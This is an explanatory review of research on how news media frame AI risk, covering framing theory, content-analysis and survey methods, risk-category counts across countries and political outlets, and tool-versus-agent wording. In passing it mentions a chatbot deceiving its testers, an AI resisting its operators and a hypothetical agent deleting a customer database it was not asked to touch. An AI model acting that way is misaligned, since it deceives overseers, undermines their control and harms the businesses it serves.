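# How the press portrays AI risk, and whether people believe AI will stay under human control

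## What is a press frame, and what does it mean to believe that AI will stay subordinate?

Press coverage of AI risk is journalism that treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible source of harm, from biased software and lost jobs to machines that nobody can switch off. Few readers have been inside an AI laboratory, so they learn much of what they know about the more distant dangers from journalists, films and other people. Researchers therefore ask how the news portrays AI and whether that portrayal changes what the public believes. An important belief here is that AI will always remain under human control, however capable it becomes. Someone who is sure of this can set aside warnings about losing control of AI, and may read the same headline quite differently from someone who is not.

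Press coverage might strengthen the belief that AI will stay subordinate, weaken it or have no effect on it. To find out which, researchers have to measure what the press prints separately from what people believe.

### Frames and agendas

The term "frame" goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1974 book *Frame Analysis*. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) summarises his argument that people cannot understand the world fully, so they use schemas, which he called "primary frameworks", to sort and interpret new information. A passer-by who sees two men grappling on a pavement may take it for a fight, a rehearsal or a rescue, and will notice different details in each case. Nobody has to design these frameworks, and people mostly pick them up without noticing.

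Media researchers extended the idea of a frame from people's minds to texts. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting certain parts of a situation and making them "more salient" in a text to promote a particular view of it. "Salient" means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The view can have four parts: what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy. A text may contain only some of the four parts, and many of its sentences may contain none.

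Suppose a company's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the company does not offer. One newspaper reports that a careless firm released an untested product to the public, and quotes a lawyer who wants fines. Another reports that the chatbot invented its own policy, and quotes a scientist who doubts that anyone can predict such systems. Both reports are accurate, but they suggest different causes and therefore different remedies.

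Entman gives as much weight to what a frame leaves out as to what it includes. He argues that in the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, news coverage offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly figured, he says, because no one in the political elite was arguing for it. A count of articles for and against immediate war would have shown a lively dispute, but not that negotiation was largely missing from it.

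Agenda setting concerns how much attention an issue gets. The classic study, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, built on the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press may have little success in dictating opinions but is "stunningly successful" in choosing the subjects its readers think about. If newspapers tripled their coverage of AI in a month and more people then named AI as one of the country's main problems, that would be agenda setting, whether the stories were admiring or alarmed. Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish agenda setting from framing as the difference between whether people think about an issue and how they think about it.

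Maxwell McCombs himself later disputed the distinction between agenda setting and framing, arguing that framing is a refined form of agenda setting because it makes some aspects of an issue more prominent than others. Scheufele and Tewksbury side with researchers who think the two work through different psychological mechanisms. Heavy coverage makes an issue accessible, meaning that it comes to mind easily. A frame makes one idea applicable to another. For example, a story that compares AI laboratories with the builders of the atomic bomb gives readers a reason to judge AI by what they think of nuclear weapons. Scheufele and Tewksbury also conjecture that mere exposure may be enough for agenda setting, while framing needs a reader who pays attention. If they are right, a headline glimpsed on a phone could bring AI to mind without changing the reader's idea of it.

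Scholars share no single definition of "frame", as De Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory*. Scheufele and Tewksbury complain that some use the term so broadly that nearly all persuasion would count as framing. On their stricter view, a frame is a way of presenting the same content, so comparing a story about human extinction with one about biased hiring software tells us little about framing, because the subjects differ. Entman's broader sense suits AI news better, because people also dispute which danger to report. But with this broader sense, when readers of two such stories come away with different opinions, the cause may simply be that they learned different facts.

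### The subordination belief

The subordination belief is the expectation that AI will always remain under human control, whatever it becomes able to do. A person who finds today's chatbots obedient enough but has no view about later systems does not hold this belief. Strictly, a person who expects AI to stay manageable because it will never become very capable doesn't hold it either, since that prediction leaves open whether people could control a highly capable AI.

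The belief that AI will stay subordinate rules out loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Loss of control is one route to such an outcome, but a group of people could also cause it by using a perfectly obedient AI to design a pathogen. Existential risk can therefore remain even if AI stays subordinate. Present harms are the damage that AI already does or that people already blame on it, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Most of them can occur while somebody controls the system.

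People can arrive at the subordination belief by quite different reasoning, and it helps to separate three versions.

**Subordinate by nature.** On this view, a machine does only what its programmers told it to do and has no purposes of its own, so it makes no sense to talk of it escaping control. The closest research is *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which draws on interviews with AI professionals and computer analysis of newspaper articles and social media posts. It describes a running debate about the "mind" of AI, with a passive tool at one end and a humanlike "digital mind" at the other. The by-nature view belongs at the tool end. The view also assumes a particular way of making AI. The paper contrasts expert systems, which developers design from the top down, with capabilities that emerge from the bottom up when developers apply enormous computing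 power. The claim that a machine does only what its programmers told it has a plain meaning when people have written every rule, but a much less plain one when a system has learned its behaviour from data.

People who believe AI will stay **subordinate by engineering** accept that a system could in principle escape human control, but expect developers to prevent this through testing, off switches and training that makes systems follow instructions. They are predicting that this technical problem has a solution, and that developers will find it in time and use it.

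**Subordinate by institutions.** In this version, control comes mainly from outside the machine. Legislators pass laws, courts award damages, firms protect their reputations and users abandon products that misbehave. Someone can believe this and still expect engineers to fail fairly often, just as someone can know that aircraft sometimes break and still trust air travel because of inspectors and accident investigators.

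The differences between these versions of the belief matter because different news would weaken each one. A report that a chatbot deceived its testers counts against the idea that machines only follow orders, and it may worry someone who relies on engineers to keep AI under control. Someone who trusts institutions could find it reassuring, since the testers caught the deception and a newspaper reported it. A pollster who asks only whether AI will stay under control would miss these differences, because people who hold any of the three versions would answer "yes".

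### What people expect and what they want

Consider two poll questions, both invented for illustration:

- Do you think that in 2050 people will still be able to shut down any AI system they choose?
- Should governments make sure that people can always shut down any AI system?

The first is an expectation question, about what will happen, and the second is a preference question, about what should happen. A respondent can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second, since fear that control will fail is a good reason to want a law. Another may answer yes and then no because she thinks control is secure and sees no need for governments to act. So if 85 percent of a sample said yes to the preference question, the share who expect control to last could be almost anything.

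Survey questions about worry don't measure whether people expect AI to stay under human control. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stress that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. A person may be very worried about an event they give a one-in-twenty chance of happening. A calm respondent may expect AI to escape control but not mind, or not think about it often.

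### How researchers measure the press

Content analysis means systematically coding and counting what appears in a defined set of texts. Researchers begin by choosing outlets. For their study of the 1968 American presidential campaign in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, McCombs and Shaw ran a pretest to learn where local voters got their political news. They identified nine sources: four regional newspapers, the *New York Times*, two news magazines and two television networks. Researchers now more often search a database. Anthis and colleagues searched a global collection of English-language newspapers for articles published between January 2018 and June 2024 and found 530,445. They kept 371,312 after removing non-English, very short and badly scanned texts.

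The search words and the amount of text analysed from each article both affect the result. Anthis and colleagues searched for "autonomous vehicle", "big data" and "bot" alongside "artificial intelligence" because they wanted to map the whole field. Articles about loss of control will make up a smaller share of such a broad collection than of one built from the phrase "AI safety", even if journalists wrote the same number of them. The team also kept only the passages within two sentences of a search word, about 84 words per article out of an average of 789. When they analysed complete articles, the results were similar, though fewer of the topics were specific to AI.

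The next step is a coding scheme, a list of categories with rules for applying them. McCombs and Shaw sorted news items and voters' answers into 15 categories. They also used fixed criteria to separate major news items from minor ones. For example, a television story counted as major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was among the three lead stories. Such rules address Entman's complaint about cruder studies, in which coders add up positive and negative statements as if a front-page headline and a remark in the last paragraph were equally important.

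Two people should be able to apply the scheme to the same article and reach the same answer. To check this, researchers have coders work independently on a shared batch and compare the results; McCombs and Shaw report reliability above .90. Raw agreement can flatter, however, when a category is rare. Suppose that each of two coders marks a random 10 percent of articles as mentioning extinction. They will agree on 82 percent of articles (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) by luck alone. The statistic called kappa corrects for this:

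kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Those coders score zero with 82 percent agreement and only 0.5 with 91 percent. Anthis and colleagues, whose first author coded their interviews alone, warn that requiring such checks can force a rigid structure on interpretive work. That is a fair defence of a study that sets out to develop ideas, but a claim that some percentage of articles uses a certain frame needs the check, because it implies that another coder would have reached the same count.

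Even a careful count of frames describes only the texts. As Entman points out, salience also depends on the reader, so finding a frame in an article does not show that it influenced anyone.

### How researchers measure opinion

A survey estimates a population's views from the answers of a few of its members. The estimate is most reliable when those members are chosen at random. McCombs and Shaw drew names at random from the lists of registered voters in five precincts, then used a filter question to find 100 people who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, so their results describe undecided voters in one town. Many online polls instead recruit volunteers and weight their answers to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting helps only to the extent that those traits account for how volunteers differ from everyone else.

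The margin of error says how far a random sample is likely to stray from the population by luck. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the usual 95 percent margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a share near one half, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 respondents and nearly 10 with 100. The margin for the difference between two polls of 1,000 people each is more than 4 points, so a rise from 50 to 53 percent between one year and the next may be due to sampling error alone.

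The formula does not account for bad samples or question wording. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the cautious programme was described as one that would "save" 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 would die, 22 percent did. Few AI polls will have a wording effect as large as 50 points, but Dreksler and colleagues say that survey results about AI depend heavily on question framing, as well as on sampling and timing. A question about whether AI will "remain a tool" and one about whether it could "escape human control" may draw different answers from the same person.

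Researchers connect news with opinion by comparing measurements of each. McCombs and Shaw compared the space that the media gave to the main campaign issues with the importance that voters gave them, and found a correlation of .967 out of a maximum of 1. They said this did not prove agenda setting. The figure rests on a handful of issues, and it compares voters as a group with the media as a group, so it cannot show that people who saw more coverage of an issue cared more about it. Journalists and voters might also have been responding to the same events, such as the war in Vietnam and the campaign's frequent talk of law and order.

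## Which AI threats does the press report, and how often?

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of *New York Times* coverage. They paid online workers to judge how optimistic or pessimistic each passage mentioning AI was and to identify the hopes and fears it contained. Discussion of AI rose sharply from 2009, and it was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. But worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years, as did ethical concerns and fears for jobs.

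### Before and after ChatGPT

For some years, later research mostly agreed with this picture. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors examined 30 published studies. Most of the studies found that reporting on AI had increased strongly, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

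*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) analyzed 5,846 English-language articles from the months before and after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Attention to AI rose tenfold. The researchers also hand-coded sentences containing words for danger. After the launch, more of these sentences presented AI as the source of the danger, and fewer presented it as a solution to some other problem.

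They also note that coverage of AI grew so much that almost any subject connected with it took up more space than before, even if its share of the total fell. If a theme's share halves while total coverage rises tenfold, the press still publishes five times as much about that theme.

In *We Need to Understand the Effect of Narratives about Generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2024), the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues looked at the tone of AI news. The Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from the Berlin university where one of the co-authors teaches, reports that AI news surged in 2023, largely because of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). It also reports that 46 percent of the articles on generative AI were negative and that positive coverage declined.

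Gilardi and colleagues distinguish four narratives in the debate:

- Future AI could escape human control, with results as bad as human extinction (the existential risk narrative).
- AI will solve global problems and its risks are minimal, so development should go faster (the "effective accelerationist" narrative).
- The dangers that deserve attention are current ones, such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access to the technology.
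- Governments need rules that deal with existential and immediate risks together.

The 46 percent figure doesn't measure how common each of these narratives was. An article about deepfakes and an article about extinction both count as negative, even though people often tell the third narrative to argue against the first.

A total for the whole of 2023 also can't show what caused the surge. ChatGPT was spreading that year, but two other events also made news around the world. In March, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, many leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Separating their effect from ChatGPT's would require weekly or monthly counts by type of risk.

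*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) comes closer to this. It sorts opinion articles in Swedish newspapers by whether their main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. The number of articles jumped from January 2023, before either open letter. Articles on short-term risks increased most, and those on long-term risks increased more modestly. One article on long-term risk accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. But in most articles, the main argument was not about risk. One of these argued that Sweden should invest in its data-driven economy to avoid falling behind other countries.

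### News from 27 countries

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), has the broadest count of specific threats. They began by searching GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, for 41 terms in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. The terms ranged from "artificial intelligence" and "ChatGPT" to "facial recognition", "virtual reality" and "weapons system".

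The search returned 1,218,058 web addresses. The researchers kept only those from national news outlets, which removed corporate and technical blogs. They then dropped outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had not rated, which left 163,314 addresses. Most of these led to paywalls, sign-up pages or missing articles, so the final corpus contains 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries.

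There were too many articles to read and code by hand, so the team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model first picked out 32,439 articles that described any effect of AI on people or society, good or bad. It then wrote a one-sentence summary of every negative effect in those articles, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two researchers independently sorted 1,060 summaries into types of risk. Their agreement was 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

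The researchers grouped the types into 12 broad categories and reported article shares for the six the model recognised best. An article can appear in more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, financial instability, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, bias, copyright, crime | 32.9% |
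| Cognitive | Over-reliance, mental health, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech, child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

The press reports societal risks far more often than any other kind, and existential risks rank fifth of the six categories. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage focuses more on tangible, present risks than on the danger of superintelligence that some public figures emphasise.

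However, the ranking depends partly on how broad the categories are. "Societal" covers six types of risk, from unemployment to defamation, while "existential" is a single type. Economic risks alone appear in 25.3 percent of the articles, deception and manipulation in 18.5 percent, privacy in 13.6 percent and discrimination in 13.0 percent. Each is still much more common than existential risk, but by a ratio of less than seven to one.

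Existential risk ranks higher in the sample that the two researchers coded by hand, before they did any grouping. It accounts for 38 of the 1,060 summaries, eighth among 30 types of risk and just ahead of discrimination and the political use of AI, with 37 each. On this evidence, existential risk is a middling subject in AI news, well behind jobs and fraud.

GPT-4o's labelling errors suggest that the published share for existential risk is somewhat too high. The model found 95 percent of the items that human coders had put in that category (a recall of 0.95), but the coders had placed a quarter of the items it labelled existential in other categories (a precision of 0.75). In the test sample, it therefore labelled about 48 items existential, compared with the coders' 38. It also correctly identified only about five of the 97 summaries that the coders said described no real harm, and it filed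 most of the others under some kind of risk.

The prompt in the paper's appendix defines "existential threats" in terms of unequal access to AI and fairness, nearly copying its definition of ethical risks. If the researchers ran the prompt in that form, the model must have relied on the label rather than the definition. The high recall suggests that it did, but defining the label in terms of extinction might have produced fewer false positives.

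### How the base changes the share

The figure of 7.2 percent is a share of articles that mention a negative effect of AI. Someone could easily repeat it as a share of AI news in general, which would be wrong. Multiplying it by the number of articles it refers to gives the number that mention existential risk:

0.0724 × 16,312 ≈ 1,181 articles

Those 1,181 articles can then be divided by three different totals from the same study:

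- 1,181 / 16,312 = 7.2 percent of articles that mention a negative effect of AI
- 1,181 / 32,439 = 3.6 percent of articles that mention any effect of AI
- 1,181 / 42,853 = 2.8 percent of all AI articles in the corpus

Existential risk appears in about one in 14 articles about harm and about one in 36 articles about AI. The model labelled 1,647 of the 47,731 summaries of separate harms (3.5 percent) as existential.

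The order of the categories is the same whichever set of articles is used as the base. Societal risks fall from 50.6 percent to about 19 percent when the base is all AI articles, but they remain seven times as common as existential risks. The base matters most when comparing two studies. If one study reports 7 percent for 2024 and another reports 3 percent for 2025, coverage of existential risk may have halved, or the studies may have used different bases.

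Existential risk from AI is an even smaller share of everything a newspaper prints. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a set of notes on a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, reports that AI articles make up 0.9 percent of the *New York Times*'s output. If existential risk appeared in 2.8 percent of those, it would appear in about one in 4,000 of the newspaper's articles. This is a rough illustration, because the two percentages come from different samples.

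### Differences between countries

Societal risks are the most reported AI threat in every region that the 27-country study covers, from 43.0 percent of articles in the Middle East to 55.6 percent in Africa. Existential risk gets the most coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 percent, compared with 6.7 percent in North America, and the least in Africa. The Middle Eastern press covers content safety, at 15.6 percent, far more than the press elsewhere.

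The Middle Eastern articles in the corpus came from only two countries, with 1,373 of the 1,488 from Israel and the other 115 from Turkey. The United States supplied 43 percent of the whole corpus and all of Africa 4 percent, so the "global" average largely reflects American coverage.

The same three researchers compared individual countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used a similar procedure and the same period, but collected articles from only six countries and found 12,385 that mention a negative effect of AI. They also switched to the seven categories of the AI Risk Repository, a collection of published risk lists that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain. GPT-4o did better with these categories. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90 on a test of 300 summaries, compared with 0.60 across the categories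 in the 27-country study.

The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mention each type of risk.

| Type of risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
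| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

Socioeconomic and environmental risks are the most common type in the full sample, but they rank first only in the United States and South Africa. In the other four countries, the press more often reports misuse, such as disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks. The overall ranking matches the American ranking because American outlets supplied almost two-thirds of the articles.

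Differences between countries were statistically significant for every type of risk except privacy and security. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the press in South Africa and Israel may pay more attention to discrimination because of South Africa's history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East, but they say they lack the local expertise to settle the matter. The samples from both countries are also small. South Africa contributed 206 articles from three outlets, 148 of them from the *Daily Maverick*, so one newsroom's habits could look like a national trait.

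This table has no separate row for existential risk. The MIT categories place an AI that pursues its own goals, or that has dangerous capabilities, under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with programs that make mistakes and programs whose decisions nobody can explain. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer and an AI that resists its operators would both count towards the American figure of 20 percent. If people gradually lose control by handing decisions over to machines, that falls under another category, human-computer interaction. So none of these figures measures how often journalists write about loss of control.

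### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Earlier studies gave mixed results on whether AI coverage differs with an outlet's politics. Allaham and colleagues report that a 2018 British study by J. Scott Brennen and co-authors found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics, investment and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins later examined British headlines about ChatGPT and AI and found no strong polarisation.

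Allaham and colleagues sorted the US outlets in their sample into five groups by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets mention socioeconomic and environmental risks in 25.7 percent of their articles, compared with 35.1 to 40.2 percent in the other four groups. They mention malicious use more often than left-leaning outlets do (43.1 versus 36.2 percent), and also discrimination and toxicity (36.1 versus 24.9 percent). Both groups mention misinformation in about 21 percent of their articles.

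Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning outlets did, but the two groups described different victims. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's answers might disadvantage conservatives because its training data included Wikipedia. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and about a woman whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant because facial recognition software had matched her to a carjacking suspect. GPT-4o classified all of these stories as discrimination.

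Articles on misuse followed a similar pattern. Right-leaning outlets warned that government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda" or to remove conservative opinion from the internet. Left-leaning outlets warned that AI would promote extremist content and help conspiracy theorists make baseless claims of voter fraud. Both suggested that powerful people might misuse AI for political ends, but they differed on who those people were.

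The two sides also write differently about the safety of AI systems, and this difference matters more for the question of human control. Left-leaning outlets focused on weak or unreliable systems, such as a ChatGPT whose safeguards users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets focused on the possibility that AI could cause mass harm, wipe out humanity or escape human control. The 27-country study also found that existential risks appear more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent of articles) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent), while environmental risks appear less often (0.7 percent against 2.4 percent). The least biased outlets reported nearly every type of risk less often.

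Some of these contrasts probably reflect the kind of publication more than its politics. Five websites (Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post) supplied 430 of the roughly 460 right-leaning American articles. NewsBusters exists to look for liberal bias in the media, so it would naturally cover a chatbot that recommended liberal newspapers. The largest contributor on the left was Mashable, which writes mainly about technology and digital culture. The centre-right group mentions socioeconomic risks more than any other, but about four-fifths of its articles came from *Forbes* and *Fortune*, business magazines that can be expected to write about jobs and markets whatever their politics.

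The two studies seem to contradict each other about the American right, mostly because they categorize risks differently. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets in North America lead on societal risks, at 58.8 percent, but in the six-country study they come last on socioeconomic risks. Right-leaning outlets write a great deal about deception and political manipulation, which the 27-country study counts as societal risks and the MIT scheme puts under malicious use.

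In the 27-country study, 23.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand mention existential risk, the highest share for any group in any region, and 61.5 percent mention societal risks. The existential-risk figure needs particular caution because Allaham and colleagues note that such outlets are only marginally present there. Both percentages would be consistent with a sample of only 13 articles, with three mentioning existential risk and eight mentioning societal risks.

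### Business news and other languages

Business journalism is a large part of what these studies count as American AI news. In the six-country sample, *Forbes*, *Fortune*, Business Insider, CNBC, Benzinga, Fox Business and Quartz supplied 39 percent of the US articles that mention a harm. The economic angle is common outside America too. According to the notes on their 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues found that a "techno-capitalist" frame, which treats AI as a matter of technology and business, was dominant in all the regions they compared. Business journalists write about lost jobs, but they are not necessarily gloomy about AI. Maurice Vergeer's 2020 study of the Dutch press, as Allaham and colleagues summarise it, found business newspapers generally more favourable to AI than national newspapers. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) examines how the drawbacks and benefits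 reported in the American elite press vary with the outlet and the sources it cites.

Knowledge of the press in other languages is patchier. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* compares coverage before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and its subtitle describes the overall shift as "from concern to optimism", the opposite of the English-language trend towards danger. One group of Chilean articles, about the limits of what people know and can control, went against that shift, with more sadness, anger and surprise and less joy and trust. Their topics included bans on ChatGPT by Italy and Samsung, and AI models' predictions of devastating earthquakes, which scientists doubted.

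Chile may be part of a wider pattern. *The guarded engagement loop*, an article on why people hold back from using generative AI, cites a large global study of headlines. Most were neutral, and negative headlines outnumbered positive ones. Outlets in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, framed AI negatively about 24 percent of the time. Outlets in the Global South emphasized innovation more and ethics and privacy less.

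These figures can't replace a count of Chinese state media. The 27-country corpus contains 549 articles from China, all in English and so not written mainly for Chinese readers. The researchers also removed outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as "questionable", possibly including some state-run ones. The corpus has no articles from Latin America.

### What the samples leave out

Paywalls cause the largest gap in the two studies by Allaham and colleagues. The researchers obtained the text of 26 percent of the articles they wanted in the 27-country study and only 17.5 percent in the six-country study. The *New York Times* and the London *Times* are represented only by the articles that the software could reach. Free websites depend more on advertising and clicks than subscription newspapers do, which could make their coverage more sensational, though neither study tests this. The studies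 include the websites of broadcasters such as CNN and NPR, but not what they put on air. The researchers also excluded local news. A dispute over a data centre's use of water would often be a local story, so this may be one reason the environmental share is so low.

The counts also give a passing mention of extinction the same weight as a whole article about it, a weakness Entman complained of. They don't account for how many people read each article, so what a typical person read could be quite different from what the counts suggest.

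Both samples end in October 2024, so their proportions do not describe the news of 2025 or 2026, and a threat can become prominent in that time. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews 71 news articles about 36 people who reportedly suffered psychosis, suicidal thoughts or other crises after using chatbots. The reviewers warn that the reports come largely from journalists and not from verified clinical records. In the sample that Allaham and colleagues coded by hand, mental and emotional harm of every kind made up 20 of 1,060 items, about half as many as existential risk, but a new count could well reverse that order.

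## Does the press describe AI as a tool or as something that acts?

Journalists reporting the same danger from AI can describe AI as an instrument that people use and are responsible for (the tool frame) or as something that decides, wants or acts (the agent frame). Few articles state which frame they use, and readers mostly infer it from the grammar, a few verbs and the picture at the top of the page.

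### One event in three headlines

Suppose that an online furniture shop installs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, and gives it access to every server. A worker asks the agent to clear out some old test records. The agent deletes them and then deletes the customer database too. An editor could print any of these headlines:

- AI agent wipes furniture firm's customer database
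- Furniture firm lets AI software wipe its customer database
- Worker wipes furniture firm's customer database with AI tool

All three headlines fit the facts. In the first, the AI is the subject of the verb and the firm is its victim, so a reader would conclude that nobody had control when it mattered and look for the fault in the software. In the second, the firm had control and gave it away, so the blame falls on its managers, and the remedy is probably narrower access and a backup copy. In the third, the AI is a tool, like a spreadsheet, and the worker had control all along and misused it. That is harsh on her, since she never asked for the customer database to be deleted.

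The company that sold the agent appears in none of them. A fourth version, "Customer database lost in AI mishap", would blame nobody.

The third headline is consistent with the belief that machines only follow orders, but the first is hard to reconcile with it. The second fits the view that institutions can keep AI under control, because it names an organisation that a court could fine.

### Verbs, nouns and pictures

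The verb can matter as much as its subject. "Deleted" implies very little about the AI, since a power cut could also delete a database, but "decided to delete" implies a choice and "wanted to delete" implies a motive. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, traces headline verbs such as "lie", "scheme" and "want" to science fiction.

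Nanna Inie, P. Zukerman and Emily Bender sort wording that makes AI sound human into eight kinds, as Glessmer (2026) explains in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*. Such wording can attribute to a system thought, products of thought such as skills, emotion, conversation ("answering", "explaining") or helpful action. It can also use human job titles such as "tutor", names and pronouns, or biological metaphors such as "seeing". Many of the rewrites the researchers suggest make a person the subject, so "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT".

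Some language that makes AI sound alive or human is easy to miss. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to the sentence "AI systems need more and more power every year" because it makes the systems sound like growing animals and leaves out the companies that build data centres. Reporters can avoid writing that AI "wants" something, but the field's own vocabulary is full of such language, and they can hardly avoid terms like "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence".

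Pictures can also make AI seem like something that acts. A hiring program or a chatbot has no body, so picture editors often show a humanoid robot instead. The robot's face and apparent gaze may suggest an independent creature even when the article describes a tool. Even the Brookings commentary, which warns against humanlike descriptions, appears under a photograph of the robot Pepper meeting an elderly woman. Bender and Inie's article uses a picture from Better Images of AI, a project that offers editors alternatives to the usual robots.

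### How common is agent wording?

Dennis Nguyen and Magdalena Wischnewski counted such wording for their paper *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (*AI & Society*, May 2026). They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America. They then used text-matching rules to pick out the 1,631 articles that were mainly about large language models, the systems that produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

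The researchers then used a dependency parser, software that works out the grammar of a sentence, and found 2,188 sentences in which a language model was the grammatical subject. Human coders judged whether these sentences presented the model as an agent. To identify wording that implied a mind, the researchers used a published dictionary of words about mental life. Coders agreed reasonably well on both agency (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76) and mind (0.78).

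| Articles | Number | Share of the 1,631 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about language models | 1,631 | 100% |
| Present a model as an agent | 742 | 45.5% |
| Present a model as an agent with a mind | 144 | 8.8% |

Nearly half the articles about language models described a model as an agent at least once, but only about one in five of those also used words for thinking or intending. None attributed feelings to a model. The 1,631 articles in the agentic group contained 2,188 agentic sentences, little more than one each, so an article could be in the group without dwelling on the idea.

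People also cite a much smaller figure from this research, that 0.8 percent of all the AI articles (144 of 18,032) used mental wording. This is best read as a minimum, because the researchers looked for mental wording only in the articles about language models, and the calculation treats the other 16,401 as having none. A story about a self-driving car that "decided" to brake would not have counted.

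Outlets differed more than regions did. The *New York Times*, the Singaporean *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP described AI in mental terms more often than their share of articles would predict, while Nguyen and Wischnewski found no significant difference between continents (p = 0.75). They attribute the variation to editorial culture and journalistic style. But the sample averaged fewer than ten articles per outlet (144 across 15), so one or two columnists who favor such terms could raise a newspaper's ranking.

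Journalists also used mental language for different purposes. Some repeated a company's claims about its product, some used "thinks" or "knows" as ordinary shorthand, and others attacked chatbots by calling them "bullshitters". That insult implies that the software has a kind of attitude to the truth, but it doesn't promote the product, so counting humanlike words doesn't measure hype.

Only 6.19 percent of the sentences with a language model as subject, about 135 in all, explicitly denied that it had agency, as a sentence like "ChatGPT does not understand the question" would. This low share doesn't show that resistance to the agent frame was weak, because the method would miss the most common form of resistance. A journalist who thinks of ChatGPT as a tool can write that students used it, and that sentence would not be counted because its subject is the students.

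*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* covers AI more generally and uses a different technique. Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund ran 49,120 sentences mentioning AI through software that labels the role each phrase plays, such as the speaker of a statement or the instrument in an action. They then counted the sentences in which AI was a thinker or speaker. The number rose from 190 in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 1,011 in the six months after it, but the share of sentences fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent. The researchers tentatively suggest that the share fell because journalists had begun to mention AI in wider contexts, such as stories about executives and politicians.

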